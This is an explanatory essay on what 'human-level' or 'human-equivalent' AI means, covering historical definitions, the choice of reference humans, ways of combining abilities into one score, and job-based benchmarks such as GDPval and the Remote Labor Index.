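# Human-equivalence as a threshold for AI, and the terms proposed in its place

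## What a claim of human-equivalence says

In artificial intelligence (AI), human-equivalence is the threshold at which a machine does work as good as a human's, either in one domain, such as chess or translation, or in general. A machine that has passed the threshold in general is more commonly called human-level AI. Both terms overlap with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones. People often, but not always, define AGI by human ability. Forecasters have been trying to predict when such machines will arrive since 1950, but they have not all meant the same kind of machine.

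Yudkowsky (2001) defined human-equivalence explicitly in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for building a benevolent AI. The Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published the work in June of that year. The glossary defines human-equivalence as a threshold of ability in some domain. An AI that reaches it can understand human concepts and "do work as good as a human in that domain". Yudkowsky then made the much broader claim that a human-equivalent AI is one that has passed the threshold of general competence "in some sense". He called his own definition "ambiguous and arguable", and added that transhumanity, his word for intelligence substantially beyond human level, is "more blatant".

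Yudkowsky was right to be uneasy about the definition. Even within one domain, a machine can do work at least as good as a human's without understanding human concepts. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, met the first condition, but Yudkowsky himself described it in the same glossary as a search tree that won essentially by brute force, and a search tree hardly seems to understand human concepts. General competence is even harder to judge, because it has no agreed score as chess does, and the definition has only the words "in some sense" in place of a rule for deciding. Elsewhere in the book, Yudkowsky imagined a human-equivalent AI running a city's traffic system. A reader could take that to mean a machine as good as human traffic controllers, or a machine with the whole range of a human mind that happens to work in traffic control.

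### Turing, Moravec and Vinge

The idea is much older than the glossary. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question of whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before if a machine took the man's part. In the version now commonly known as the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human.

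Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. He thus specified a judge, a time limit and a passing score.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, came to the idea of human equivalence because he was impatient with slow machines. His program for steering a vehicle by television camera needed several minutes of computing for every frame. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) compared the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, with the human nervous system in two ways. He first compared them on vision. The eye handles about ten images a second and sends them down a million nerve fibres. The visual cortex is about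 a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, so Moravec estimated that human vision performs 10,000 operations on million-point images every second. A PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. He reduced this factor to about 100,000 because a computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. For the second comparison, he treated the brain as 40 billion switches, each able to change state a thousand times a second. This gave 40 trillion bits a second, which he estimated was about a million times the PDP-10's maximum.

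Moravec concluded that a million small computers "should permit human equivalence", and that a million dollars should buy that much power within ten years. He had measured processing power, and "permit" refers to what that power would make possible.

His later and more careful estimate rests on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understand what it does and have written robot vision programs that do something similar. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated that the retina makes about a million detections of edges and motion in each image, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching overall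 human behaviour should take about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate what assemblies of a thousand neurons do together. His figure allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he conceded is probably too little to simulate an actual neuron.

The least reliable step is scaling up from the retina to the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled how his own estimate had grown. In the 1970s he counted switching operations and got about one trillion operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion. In the 1990s he scaled up by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 100 trillion. This last tenfold increase came from the change in scaling method, not from a discovery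 about thinking.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) observed that most controversy about AI had concerned whether people can create "human equivalence in a machine". If they can, he argued, there is little doubt that they can construct more intelligent beings shortly afterwards. He used the idea of a "human-equivalent mind" mainly as a contrast with superhuman intelligence. Speeding up such a mind produces what he called weak superhumanity, but strong superhumanity would take more than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, speeded up until it had lived through a thousand years, would gain a single human insight. Human-equivalence here refers to the kind of thinking a mind can do, and its speed is a separate question.

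### Hardware, performance and likeness

Turing's game tests likeness to a human, Moravec's arithmetic is about equal hardware, and Yudkowsky's "work as good as a human" is a claim of equal performance. People easily switch between these meanings, but evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Some later sources distinguish the hardware sense from the others. The Foresight Institute has a page on "human equivalent processing power". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines three terms that casual speech treats as one. Human-level hardware matches the brain's information-processing ability. Human-level software matches the brain's algorithmic efficiency at the tasks the brain does. Human-level AI matches human capabilities in virtually every domain of interest, though the glossary notes that people use this term ambiguously.

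The case for separating hardware from performance is nearly as old as Moravec's estimates. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned set of notes from the files of John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, argues that even a billion times the processing power of the day, a thousand times more than Moravec asked for, might not produce human-level intelligence with the ideas then current. It also argues that the computers of the day might already have achieved it if programmed well enough. If both points are right, equal hardware is neither sufficient nor necessary for equal performance. The notes still accept that the shortest path to AI may well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

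Vinge took a middle position. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-equivalent intelligence before hardware was as powerful as a brain, though he allowed the far-fetched possibility that an artificial being could run on weaker hardware if it was literally slow. He thought it much more likely that the software would take many false starts and that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. He also reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed about how close computers were to the brain's power. A minority put the largest computers within three orders of magnitude of it, most agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years off, and another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe, which could leave computers ten orders of magnitude short. Human-equivalence in the hardware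 sense was therefore less precise than it appears, because estimates of the gap differed by a factor of ten million.

A machine could think well but so differently from a person that it loses Turing's imitation game. Turing called this objection a very strong one, and noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. He replied that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game satisfactorily anyway. Success is therefore informative, but failure can be read in several ways. The game rewards resemblance to a person, even in slowness and error. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

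An experiment with modern systems bears this out. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator chatted with a human and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which was the human. When GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, was instructed to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, interrogators picked it over the human 73 per cent of the time. When it was instructed only to convince the interrogator it was human, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

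The model was the same in both conditions and had the same abilities in mathematics and law with or without the slang, so a difference in ability does not explain the large difference in likeness. Interrogators most often explained their choices by linguistic style, and they tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. Some took a gap in knowledge as a sign that they were talking to a human, and Jones and Bergen remark that a modern language model has to feign ignorance of things most people do not know. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular personalities, therefore treats such results as evidence of brief, generic human-likeness. It adds that experienced judges detect machines better, so the likeness may weaken as judges learn what to ask.

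A system could just as conceivably match human performance without being like a human. Vinge expected some human-equivalent automation to do nothing but process signals, and he thought these systems would be "more like whales than humans".

### The claim as a formula

A claim of equal performance can take a definite form. System S passes if its scores on a set of abilities D, under conditions C, reach those of a reference human H once a rule R has combined them. Writing sᵢ(S, C) for the score of S on the i-th of n abilities under conditions C, and likewise for H, the claim is:

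R(s₁(S, C), …, sₙ(S, C)) ≥ R(s₁(H, C), …, sₙ(H, C))

Anyone who calls a system human-equivalent has chosen H, D, C and R, knowingly or not. The choice of human (H) matters because a translation program may do better than a tourist with two years of evening classes and worse than a court interpreter. The choice of abilities (D) matters because a system that matches an office worker only at on-screen tasks fails if the list also includes physical ones, such as carrying a printer upstairs. The conditions (C) matter because the same student may write a poor essay from memory in an hour and a good one with a library and a week. The rule (R) matters because a system that scores 90 and 20 on two abilities, against a person's 50 and 50, passes if R is the average (55 against 50) and fails if R is the weakest score (20 against 50).

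The formula is a simplification because it holds conditions equal for machine and human, which testers often cannot do, and assumes that someone can meaningfully quantify each ability. It still helps identify what a claim leaves out. Yudkowsky's sentence about a single domain roughly specifies D, but not which human is meant or how much time or help each side gets. His sentence about general competence specifies only S.

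The same model with the same kind of prompt can pass or fail depending on details that the claim omits, such as the passing mark and who the interrogators are. When GPT-4.5 was tested without the persona, interrogators correctly identified the human in 64 per cent of games, which fits Turing's forecast of no more than 70 per cent. Jones and Bergen used a stricter standard, under which a machine fails if interrogators pick it as the human significantly less than half the time. By that standard, the model passed with the paid online participants and failed with the undergraduates.

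### Ambiguity, vagueness and incomparability

Critics sometimes call the threshold "ill-defined" without elaborating. The term covers at least three faults, some much more serious than others.

The term "human-equivalence" is ambiguous because it has several meanings. Suppose one person says in 1998 that machines are close to human-equivalence, thinking of supercomputers that run at a few million MIPS, and another denies it, thinking of conversation. The two may agree on every fact and differ only in what they mean by the term. They can easily clear this up by saying which sense they meant and, if it was performance, which H, D, C and R.

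A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary. "Tall" is the usual example, since no single millimetre makes a person tall and people will disagree about a man of 1.82 metres. The word is still useful. A man of 2.10 metres is tall and a man of 1.50 metres is not, and if Anna is tall and Beth is taller than Anna, then Beth is tall too. Everyone who uses the word orders heights the same way and disagrees only about where to make the cut. A fairground that needs a rule can set a minimum height of 1.40 metres. The number is arbitrary, but under this rule no child is turned away while a shorter one is let in. What counts as tall also depends on the comparison group, since a tall jockey may be a short basketball player, but this does no harm as long as people say which group they mean. A threshold for AI could be vague in the same way, with a wide grey zone around it, and still mark a real difference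 between systems well below it and systems well above it.

Two things are incomparable when neither ranks above the other and they are not equal. For example, a marathon runner has far more endurance than a weightlifter, but the weightlifter is far stronger. No single scale of fitness has a place for both, so neither is fitter, and they are not equally fit either. If they were, the lifter would become the fitter of the two by adding one kilogram to his best lift and losing nothing else, and hardly anyone would accept that such a small change could decide the matter.

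The same problem affects even the hardware sense of human-equivalence. Moravec estimated that the brain has 100 million megabytes of memory and runs at 100 million MIPS. A machine with ten times that speed and a tenth of that memory can be ranked above or below the brain only after someone decides how to weigh speed against memory.

Any two sets of scores become comparable once a rule is chosen, so a defender of the threshold can argue that incomparability is only ambiguity about R. But someone who uses an ambiguous word like "bank" usually knows which meaning they intended, whereas the meaning of "human-equivalent" doesn't determine how to weigh proofs against errands. The weights have to come from a purpose. An employer filling a particular post has reasons to favor some weights over others, so the comparison may be quite definite for that employer. Someone who asks only whether AI has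 reached the human level has no such reasons. Some comparisons hold under any sensible weighting, as when a system is at least as good as the reference human at everything, but the result for a system with great strengths and great gaps depends on the weights.

Incomparability is a worse fault than vagueness. People who disagree about where "tall" begins still rank everyone in the same order, and they disagree only about cases in the middle. People who weigh abilities differently may rank the same two candidates in opposite orders, however large the differences between them, and better measurement will not settle the disagreement. Yudkowsky treated the problem as vagueness when he called transhumanity "more blatant", which assumes that nobody doubts the verdict far enough up the scale. That is true of height, but it is true of AI only if the system also improves in the abilities where it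 lags. A system that goes from good to superb at proving theorems, but still cannot plan a week's errands, has improved enormously and is no easier to compare with a human.

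## Which humans set the standard

On a single ability, a machine's score can be compared directly with a given person's, without weighing different abilities against each other. Anyone claiming human-equivalence still has to specify which person, because people differ a great deal on most tasks and a machine's score often falls within the human range.

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, gives a simple example. In the usual test, a person or a program names five categories a photograph might belong to, and the answer counts as correct if the right category is among them. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports human scores from two sources. Five people, members of the research group and their friends, got between 74 and 89 per cent right, with a median of 81. In an earlier study, the better of two annotators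 who had practised and learned many of the categories got 94.9 per cent. AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, got 84.7 per cent, and ResNet, a network from 2015, got 95.5.

| Reference human | Score | AlexNet, 2012 (84.7%) | ResNet, 2015 (95.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of five untrained people | 81% | passes | passes |
| Best of the five | 89% | fails | passes |
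| Better of two trained annotators | 94.9% | fails | passes |

By 2012, computers had reached the human level at this task if the standard was the typical untrained person, but not if it was the best of five friends.

ResNet passes every bar in the table, but it passes the last one by only 0.6 percentage points. Karlsson's *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* traces a claim in Stanford's AI Index Report 2024, that AI surpassed human baselines in image classification in 2015, to ImageNet. If the human baseline is the 94.9 per cent, it is the score of one person who labelled 1,500 images. A sample of that size gives the score a standard error of about 0.6 points, which is as large as ResNet's lead, and ResNet was scored on a different set of images. Nobody knows how well a talented and well-practised person could do, because people do not practise labelling ImageNet images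 in their spare time.

### The median adult and the skilled adult

People who say "human-level" without further comment probably have an ordinary adult in mind, but that can mean several things. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at "a well-educated adult". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school diploma. They limit the sample to this group because they want to predict how systems will do in real-world situations, which call for knowledge that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling.

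*Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) compares chatbots with the average American, then uses the 37 per cent of adults who have at least a bachelor's degree as a key benchmark for advanced tasks. By the paper's own census figures, the median adult attended college but did not get a degree, so the paper applies two different human standards under the name "average American".

For many skills, the median of all adults sets almost no standard. The median adult cannot read Japanese, so a program that recognises a few dozen characters already does better. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), another Google DeepMind framework, avoids this problem by counting only people who have the skill. For example, a program that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English.

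The scale proposed by Morris and colleagues starts at Level 0, no AI. A Level 1 or "Emerging" system equals an unskilled human or does somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system (originally "Virtuoso") the 99th. A Level 5 or "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. Each level has a narrow version, for systems with a clearly defined task, and a general version, for systems that reach the level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. Deep Blue is Exceptional but narrow. Morris and colleagues classed the ChatGPT of September 2023 as Emerging AGI because it was Competent at some tasks, such as short essays, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics.

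"Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as the best match for many earlier definitions of AGI. It places OpenAI's definition, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, closer to Exceptional AGI. Two people who both say "AGI" may therefore be using different standards, one set by the median practitioner and the other by the top 1%.

Restricting the population to skilled adults leaves open who counts as skilled. In chess, where strength is measured by Elo rating, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) cites ratings of about 800 for a beginner, 1500 for the average player and 2200 for a professional. A program rated 1500 is as strong as the average player, much stronger than the typical adult and far weaker than a professional. The phrase "adults who possess the relevant skill" could mean all chess players or only professionals,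 and the program is Competent only under the first reading.

Morris and colleagues themselves seem to mix up populations. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. Their own definition of Expert requires matching the 90th percentile of people who have the skill, which is a much higher bar. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* also notes that the paper gives no method for establishing the human benchmarks. For most tasks, nobody has collected the distribution of human performance needed to calculate the percentiles, so they are less exact than they look.

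### The best individual

Some people will call AI human-level only when it matches the best human in every field. The usual objection is that by this standard no human has human-level intelligence. A world chess champion, for example, could not match the best surgeons at surgery.

This objection makes "human-level" a poor name for the bar, but I would not say it makes the bar useless, since "better than every human at everything" is a meaningful description of a machine. Morris and colleagues sensibly reserve the bar for artificial superintelligence.

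The objection also applies to lower thresholds than its proponents usually have in mind. If the list of tasks covers many skilled trades, even a Competent AGI, which only has to match the median practitioner in most of them, has a range that no person has. A typical court interpreter, for example, is not also a typical tax lawyer and composer. Morris and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they decline to require success on every task, observing that individual humans are also inconsistent across tasks and are still generally intelligent.

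The best human score is also difficult to measure. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the highest score in their human sample, but warned that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The highest score also tends to rise with the size of the sample, so the same system could match the best of a hundred people but not the best of ten thousand. Chess avoids this problem because its best players are well known, but AI has probably raised the human standard there. Top players learn from chess programs, so Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, from 2014, is probably higher than it would have been without them.

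### Humanity together

A group of people can do better than any of its members, and test results often don't distinguish between group and individual performance. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to the research group Epoch AI, the average human score is 60 per cent, but at least two people solved each evaluation task in two attempts or fewer. A system that scores 80 per cent is therefore well above the average human, but well below human performance if that means the combined results of everyone the foundation tested.

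For *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people in a conference room, paying them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each task they solved. The participants succeeded on 62 per cent of 13,405 attempts. The researchers then dropped every evaluation task that fewer than two people had solved. This selection guarantees that the claim that people can solve all of the tasks is true, so the claim is very little evidence of how good people are at such puzzles.

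It would not take unusual talent to produce this result. Suppose that ten people try a puzzle and each has an independent 60 per cent chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4¹⁰ − 10 × 0.6 × 0.4⁹ ≈ 0.998

Ten ordinary solvers would therefore meet the "two people" standard on almost every puzzle. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but the gap between 60 and 100 per cent can be explained without assuming that any of the solvers were exceptional.

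The human average also depends on which attempts are counted and how they are combined. The 62 per cent includes attempts at tasks that the researchers later discarded. Without those tasks, the average is 66 per cent if every attempt counts equally and 75 per cent if the results are first grouped by task. A system that scores 70 per cent is therefore above or below the average human depending on which of these two methods is used.

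The earlier ARC puzzles produced similar results. In *H-ARC* (2024), ten online participants attempted each puzzle, and 98.8 per cent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of them. The paper argues that this shows what human intelligence is in principle capable of. That seems right as a claim about the species, but not about a typical person, since the average score on the public evaluation set was only 64 per cent.

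Neither study let people work together. A laboratory or a company divides up its work, checks it and passes on what it learns, so it may solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. If the standard is what people can do together, pooled scores from people working alone probably set it too low.

### How testers measure people

A human baseline is the score that people get on the test a machine takes. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving a large sample of people the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions, response format and tools, and then reporting what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. This lets readers choose their own threshold.

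In 2025, Wei and co-authors reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of large AI models. They found that the methods were generally neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support confident comparisons between humans and AI. They also wrote a checklist for researchers who collect or report such baselines.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, developers should state how many people took part in the human test, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. A reader who does not know whether the participants were first-year students or working virologists cannot tell what "above the human baseline" means. Developers should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test, and those with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about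 their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports that AI developers published in spring 2025 with the full standard and found that they differed noticeably from its criteria.

Even well-known benchmarks have based their human standard on very few people. Chollet and colleagues say that the initial human scores on the first ARC benchmark's private tasks, 97 and 98 per cent, came from two people. The newest version consists of interactive environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that ten people attempted each environment, and that an environment was eligible for inclusion only if at least two people fully solved it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the panel as small and uncontrolled.

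ARC Prize has since changed the reference human for measuring efficiency on this benchmark from the second-best player on each level to the median player. This change and a higher cap on the score for each level together raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point. An increase of that size matters much more for a system that scores 1 per cent than for one that scores 60 per cent.

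### How wide the human range is

The choice of reference human would matter much less if all humans were close together in intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks they are. He puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on a wide scale of intelligence, whereas he says other people put them at opposite ends of a narrower one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has drawn much the same picture. The main argument for it is that human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals or other possible brains. Getting from a dull human mind to a brilliant one may therefore take little engineering compared with reaching the dull one. If that is right, AI will pass through the human range quickly, and people can treat the range as a point without much harm.

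AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that the human range is large compared with the range of ability below it, at least on tasks people care about. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of entrants scored 0 and someone scored 100. A 1957 study of laboratories found that the top researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive.

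AI Impacts also measured how long machines took to get from the level of a weak human to that of the best. The chess estimate starts with a 1957 program rated about 800 and ends in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. It does not use Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Kasparov, because winning one match does not show that the machine was the stronger player overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) ends in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player and a later version then beat that AlphaGo in 89 games out of 100. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* ends in 1994, when the program Chinook took the title from Marion Tinsley. Tinsley withdrew because of illness after six drawn games, so Chinook was at best close to his level.

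| Task | First attempt to weak human level | Weak human level to best human level |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years (1957–2006) |
| English draughts | about 4 years | about 38 years (about 1956–1994) |
| Go | under 19 years | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) |
| ImageNet | over 14 years | 3 years (2012–2015) |

AI Impacts (2020) also found that AI took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft.

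The early dates are rough, since AI Impacts could not find the original source for the 1957 chess rating and calls its draughts data somewhat unreliable. Even if the dates are off by several years, machines reached the level of the weakest human board-game players quickly and then took decades to reach the best. ImageNet fits Yudkowsky's view better, because most of the time passed before machines reached the level of the untrained human. But the ImageNet range runs only from the median of five untrained people to one practised annotator, and machines might have taken longer to match a world champion of image labelling, if there were one.

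A good reply from Yudkowsky's side is that chess players differ partly because some have studied the game for thousands of hours, so the gap between a beginner and a champion is not a gap in general intelligence. AI Impacts accepts that most of its examples are board games and that general intelligence may behave differently from particular skills, for this and other reasons. It also doubts that human variation reveals much about how hard it is to improve a mind. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability however easy or hard improvement was, just as breaking random parts can make a machine worse even if adding random parts would not make it better.

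The same point weakens the argument from similar brains. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but the worst of them are still far slower than the best. Yudkowsky and AI Impacts could also both be right, since his argument is about the design of minds in general and their evidence is about performance at particular tasks. I think the evidence on performance is more useful for predicting when a machine will do a particular job as well as people do.

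More recent cases suggest that crossings have become faster. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best AI scores on the first ARC benchmark rose from 20 per cent in 2020 to only about 34 per cent in early 2024. Late that year, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 88 per cent using a great deal of computing power. The average online participant in *H-ARC* had scored 64 per cent, though on a different set of puzzles. Public versions of o3 scored lower (one got 53 per cent), so the crossing was less clear than the preview suggested. On ARC-AGI-2, the best system in May 2025 scored 3 per cent, and AI has since passed the human average of 60. These cases come from a single family of puzzles and show AI overtaking the average person, not crossing the whole human range.

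Whether the human level can be treated as a point therefore depends on the task and the precision needed. If chess programs had improved steadily from 1957 to 2006, they would have gained about 43 rating points a year, passing the average player around 1973 and reaching professional level around 1990. A forecast that computers would play chess "at the human level" by 1980 would have been right for the average player but a decade too early for the professional. When machines go from a poor human score to an excellent one in only a year or two, the choice of human changes the date by less than the margin of error most forecasters could hope for.

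## Which abilities are on the list

Someone who has chosen a reference human still has to list the abilities in which the machine must match that person. The usual answer is "everything a human can do", which leaves the abilities unlisted. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) complain in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* that people often define human intelligence "by pointing", as whatever most humans have. A tester using that definition knows to look for abilities in humans, but not which ones to test or how many there are.

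The number of human abilities on the list depends on how finely the tester divides them. Driving can be one item or three (motorways, city streets and parking), so a machine that can handle only motorways scores zero out of one or one out of three. People also keep learning new skills. A complete list made in 1950 would not have included web design. Any actual test therefore covers only some human abilities, and most testers choose them either from the jobs people do for pay or from the mental faculties that intelligence tests measure.

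### Lists made from jobs

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, a 2005 article in *AI Magazine*. AI passes this test when it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress towards the human level is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. *Beyond the Turing Test*, an essay on the same theme, reduces the question to whether an AI can "hold down a job".

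Jobs are a convenient basis for the list because governments already catalogue them. The US Department of Labor, for example, maintains a database of the tasks in each occupation. Employers also have standards for acceptable work. But whether work is paid is an odd guide to ability. The list includes looking after other people's children but not one's own, though the two take much the same skills.

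OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is stricter than Nilsson's test because the machine has to be better than people, not just acceptable, but looser because it only has to be better at most of the work. The charter does not specify whether "most" refers to jobs, working hours or wages. If non-physical work makes up more than half of the total, a system could meet the definition without being able to do any physical work.

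### GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built a test for OpenAI, *GDPval*, that comes fairly close to the charter's wording. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 per cent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector they picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all. An occupation counted as mostly digital if at least 60 per cent of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, are done on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client from a spreadsheet of prices.

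For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect, partly because xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Human graders agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time, so differences of a few points between models may not mean much.

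The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional on 47.6 per cent of tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score, 74 per cent (60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties), according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review by Epoch AI (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

Progress since then has not been uniform. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran GPT-6 Astra on its own adaptation of the GDPval tasks. Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On the usual Elo scale, Astra's work would win about 44 per cent of direct comparisons with Sol's. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, which may partly explain the gap. The ratings compare models with each other, so they do not measure how often either model matches a professional.

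### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) also tests AI on paid work, but it uses projects that people had already completed instead of new tasks written by experts. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI developed the index. Most of its 240 projects come from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished product. One project calls for a 3D model of earbuds and five animations of their features, and another calls for an arrangement of *Singing in the Rain* for particular instruments. The average project took a professional 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

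Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority. The AI succeeds if its work is at least as good and a "reasonable client" would accept it. The researchers tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The reported agreement rate between evaluators was 94.4 per cent. Chance alone could produce a similar rate, because almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3 per cent of projects would agree 94 per cent of the time. But many of the failures were obvious. Some agents delivered corrupted files, and one video ran for 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

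The best agent in the first round, Manus, completed 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, as of July 2026, the results were 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, has the same three models at the top. Some of the improvement probably comes from better tools and longer time limits.

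Human judges still matter for this test. When the Center for AI Safety used an AI agent as the judge, it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom, made with an image generator, alongside a crude and malformed 3D model whose flaws a judge can see only by opening it in the right software.

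### Why the two tests disagree

The gap between the tests is just as large when the same models take both. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 per cent on GDPval and completed 1.7 per cent of the freelance projects. GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on 71 per cent of GDPval tasks on its highest reasoning setting, and completed 2.5 per cent of the freelance projects on a medium setting.

The gap between the two tests probably comes mostly from the kind of work. The passing mark doesn't obviously explain it, since on both tests the AI passes if its work is as good as the professional's. GDPval tasks mostly involve research and writing, and usually produce documents, spreadsheets or slides. The freelance projects lean towards video, animation, design and 3D models, partly because the researchers kept only work that evaluators could inspect in a web viewer. They left out back-end development, the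 programming behind a website that visitors never see, and AI might well have done better at it. Agents had some of their few successes on freelance projects that resembled GDPval tasks, such as report writing.

Brand and Burnham also point to the length of the freelance projects. GDPval gives this some support, because AI did worse on its longer tasks. But the Center for AI Safety later found that AI's success rate on the freelance projects was no lower for those that took humans longer, and if anything was slightly higher. Length is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gap. Unsuitable software may explain some of it, since the early agents worked on Linux computers that could not run Photoshop.

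In February 2026, there was good evidence both that AI did at least as well as professionals on about three-quarters of tasks and that it could do about 4 per cent of projects, because the two figures were based on different lists of work.

### Lists made from mental faculties

The other common approach is to list the abilities that psychologists test in people, such as general knowledge, language, mathematics, reasoning, memory, visual and auditory perception, and speed of thought. *A Definition of AGI*, for example, scores AI on ten such abilities.

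A list of faculties depends less on the job market and can help explain results on job tests. Mazeika and colleagues found that many of the freelance projects failed because agents could not check their work and fix mistakes, especially when this meant looking closely at a building design or playing through a game. An agent that got better at checking its work would probably improve at many jobs at once, including some that do not exist yet.

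Such lists usually leave out manual skill, motivation and most of what people do in groups. Researchers also disagree about which faculties matter. Dietrich and colleagues cite a list of five prominent aspects of human intelligence: memory for past and future events, inventing and using tools, solving problems in many domains, social cognition, and language. Standard intelligence tests involve a lot of language but very little inventing of tools. Dietrich and colleagues also cite the view that nobody can understand human intelligence apart from the human senses and body, which would make any purely mental list incomplete.

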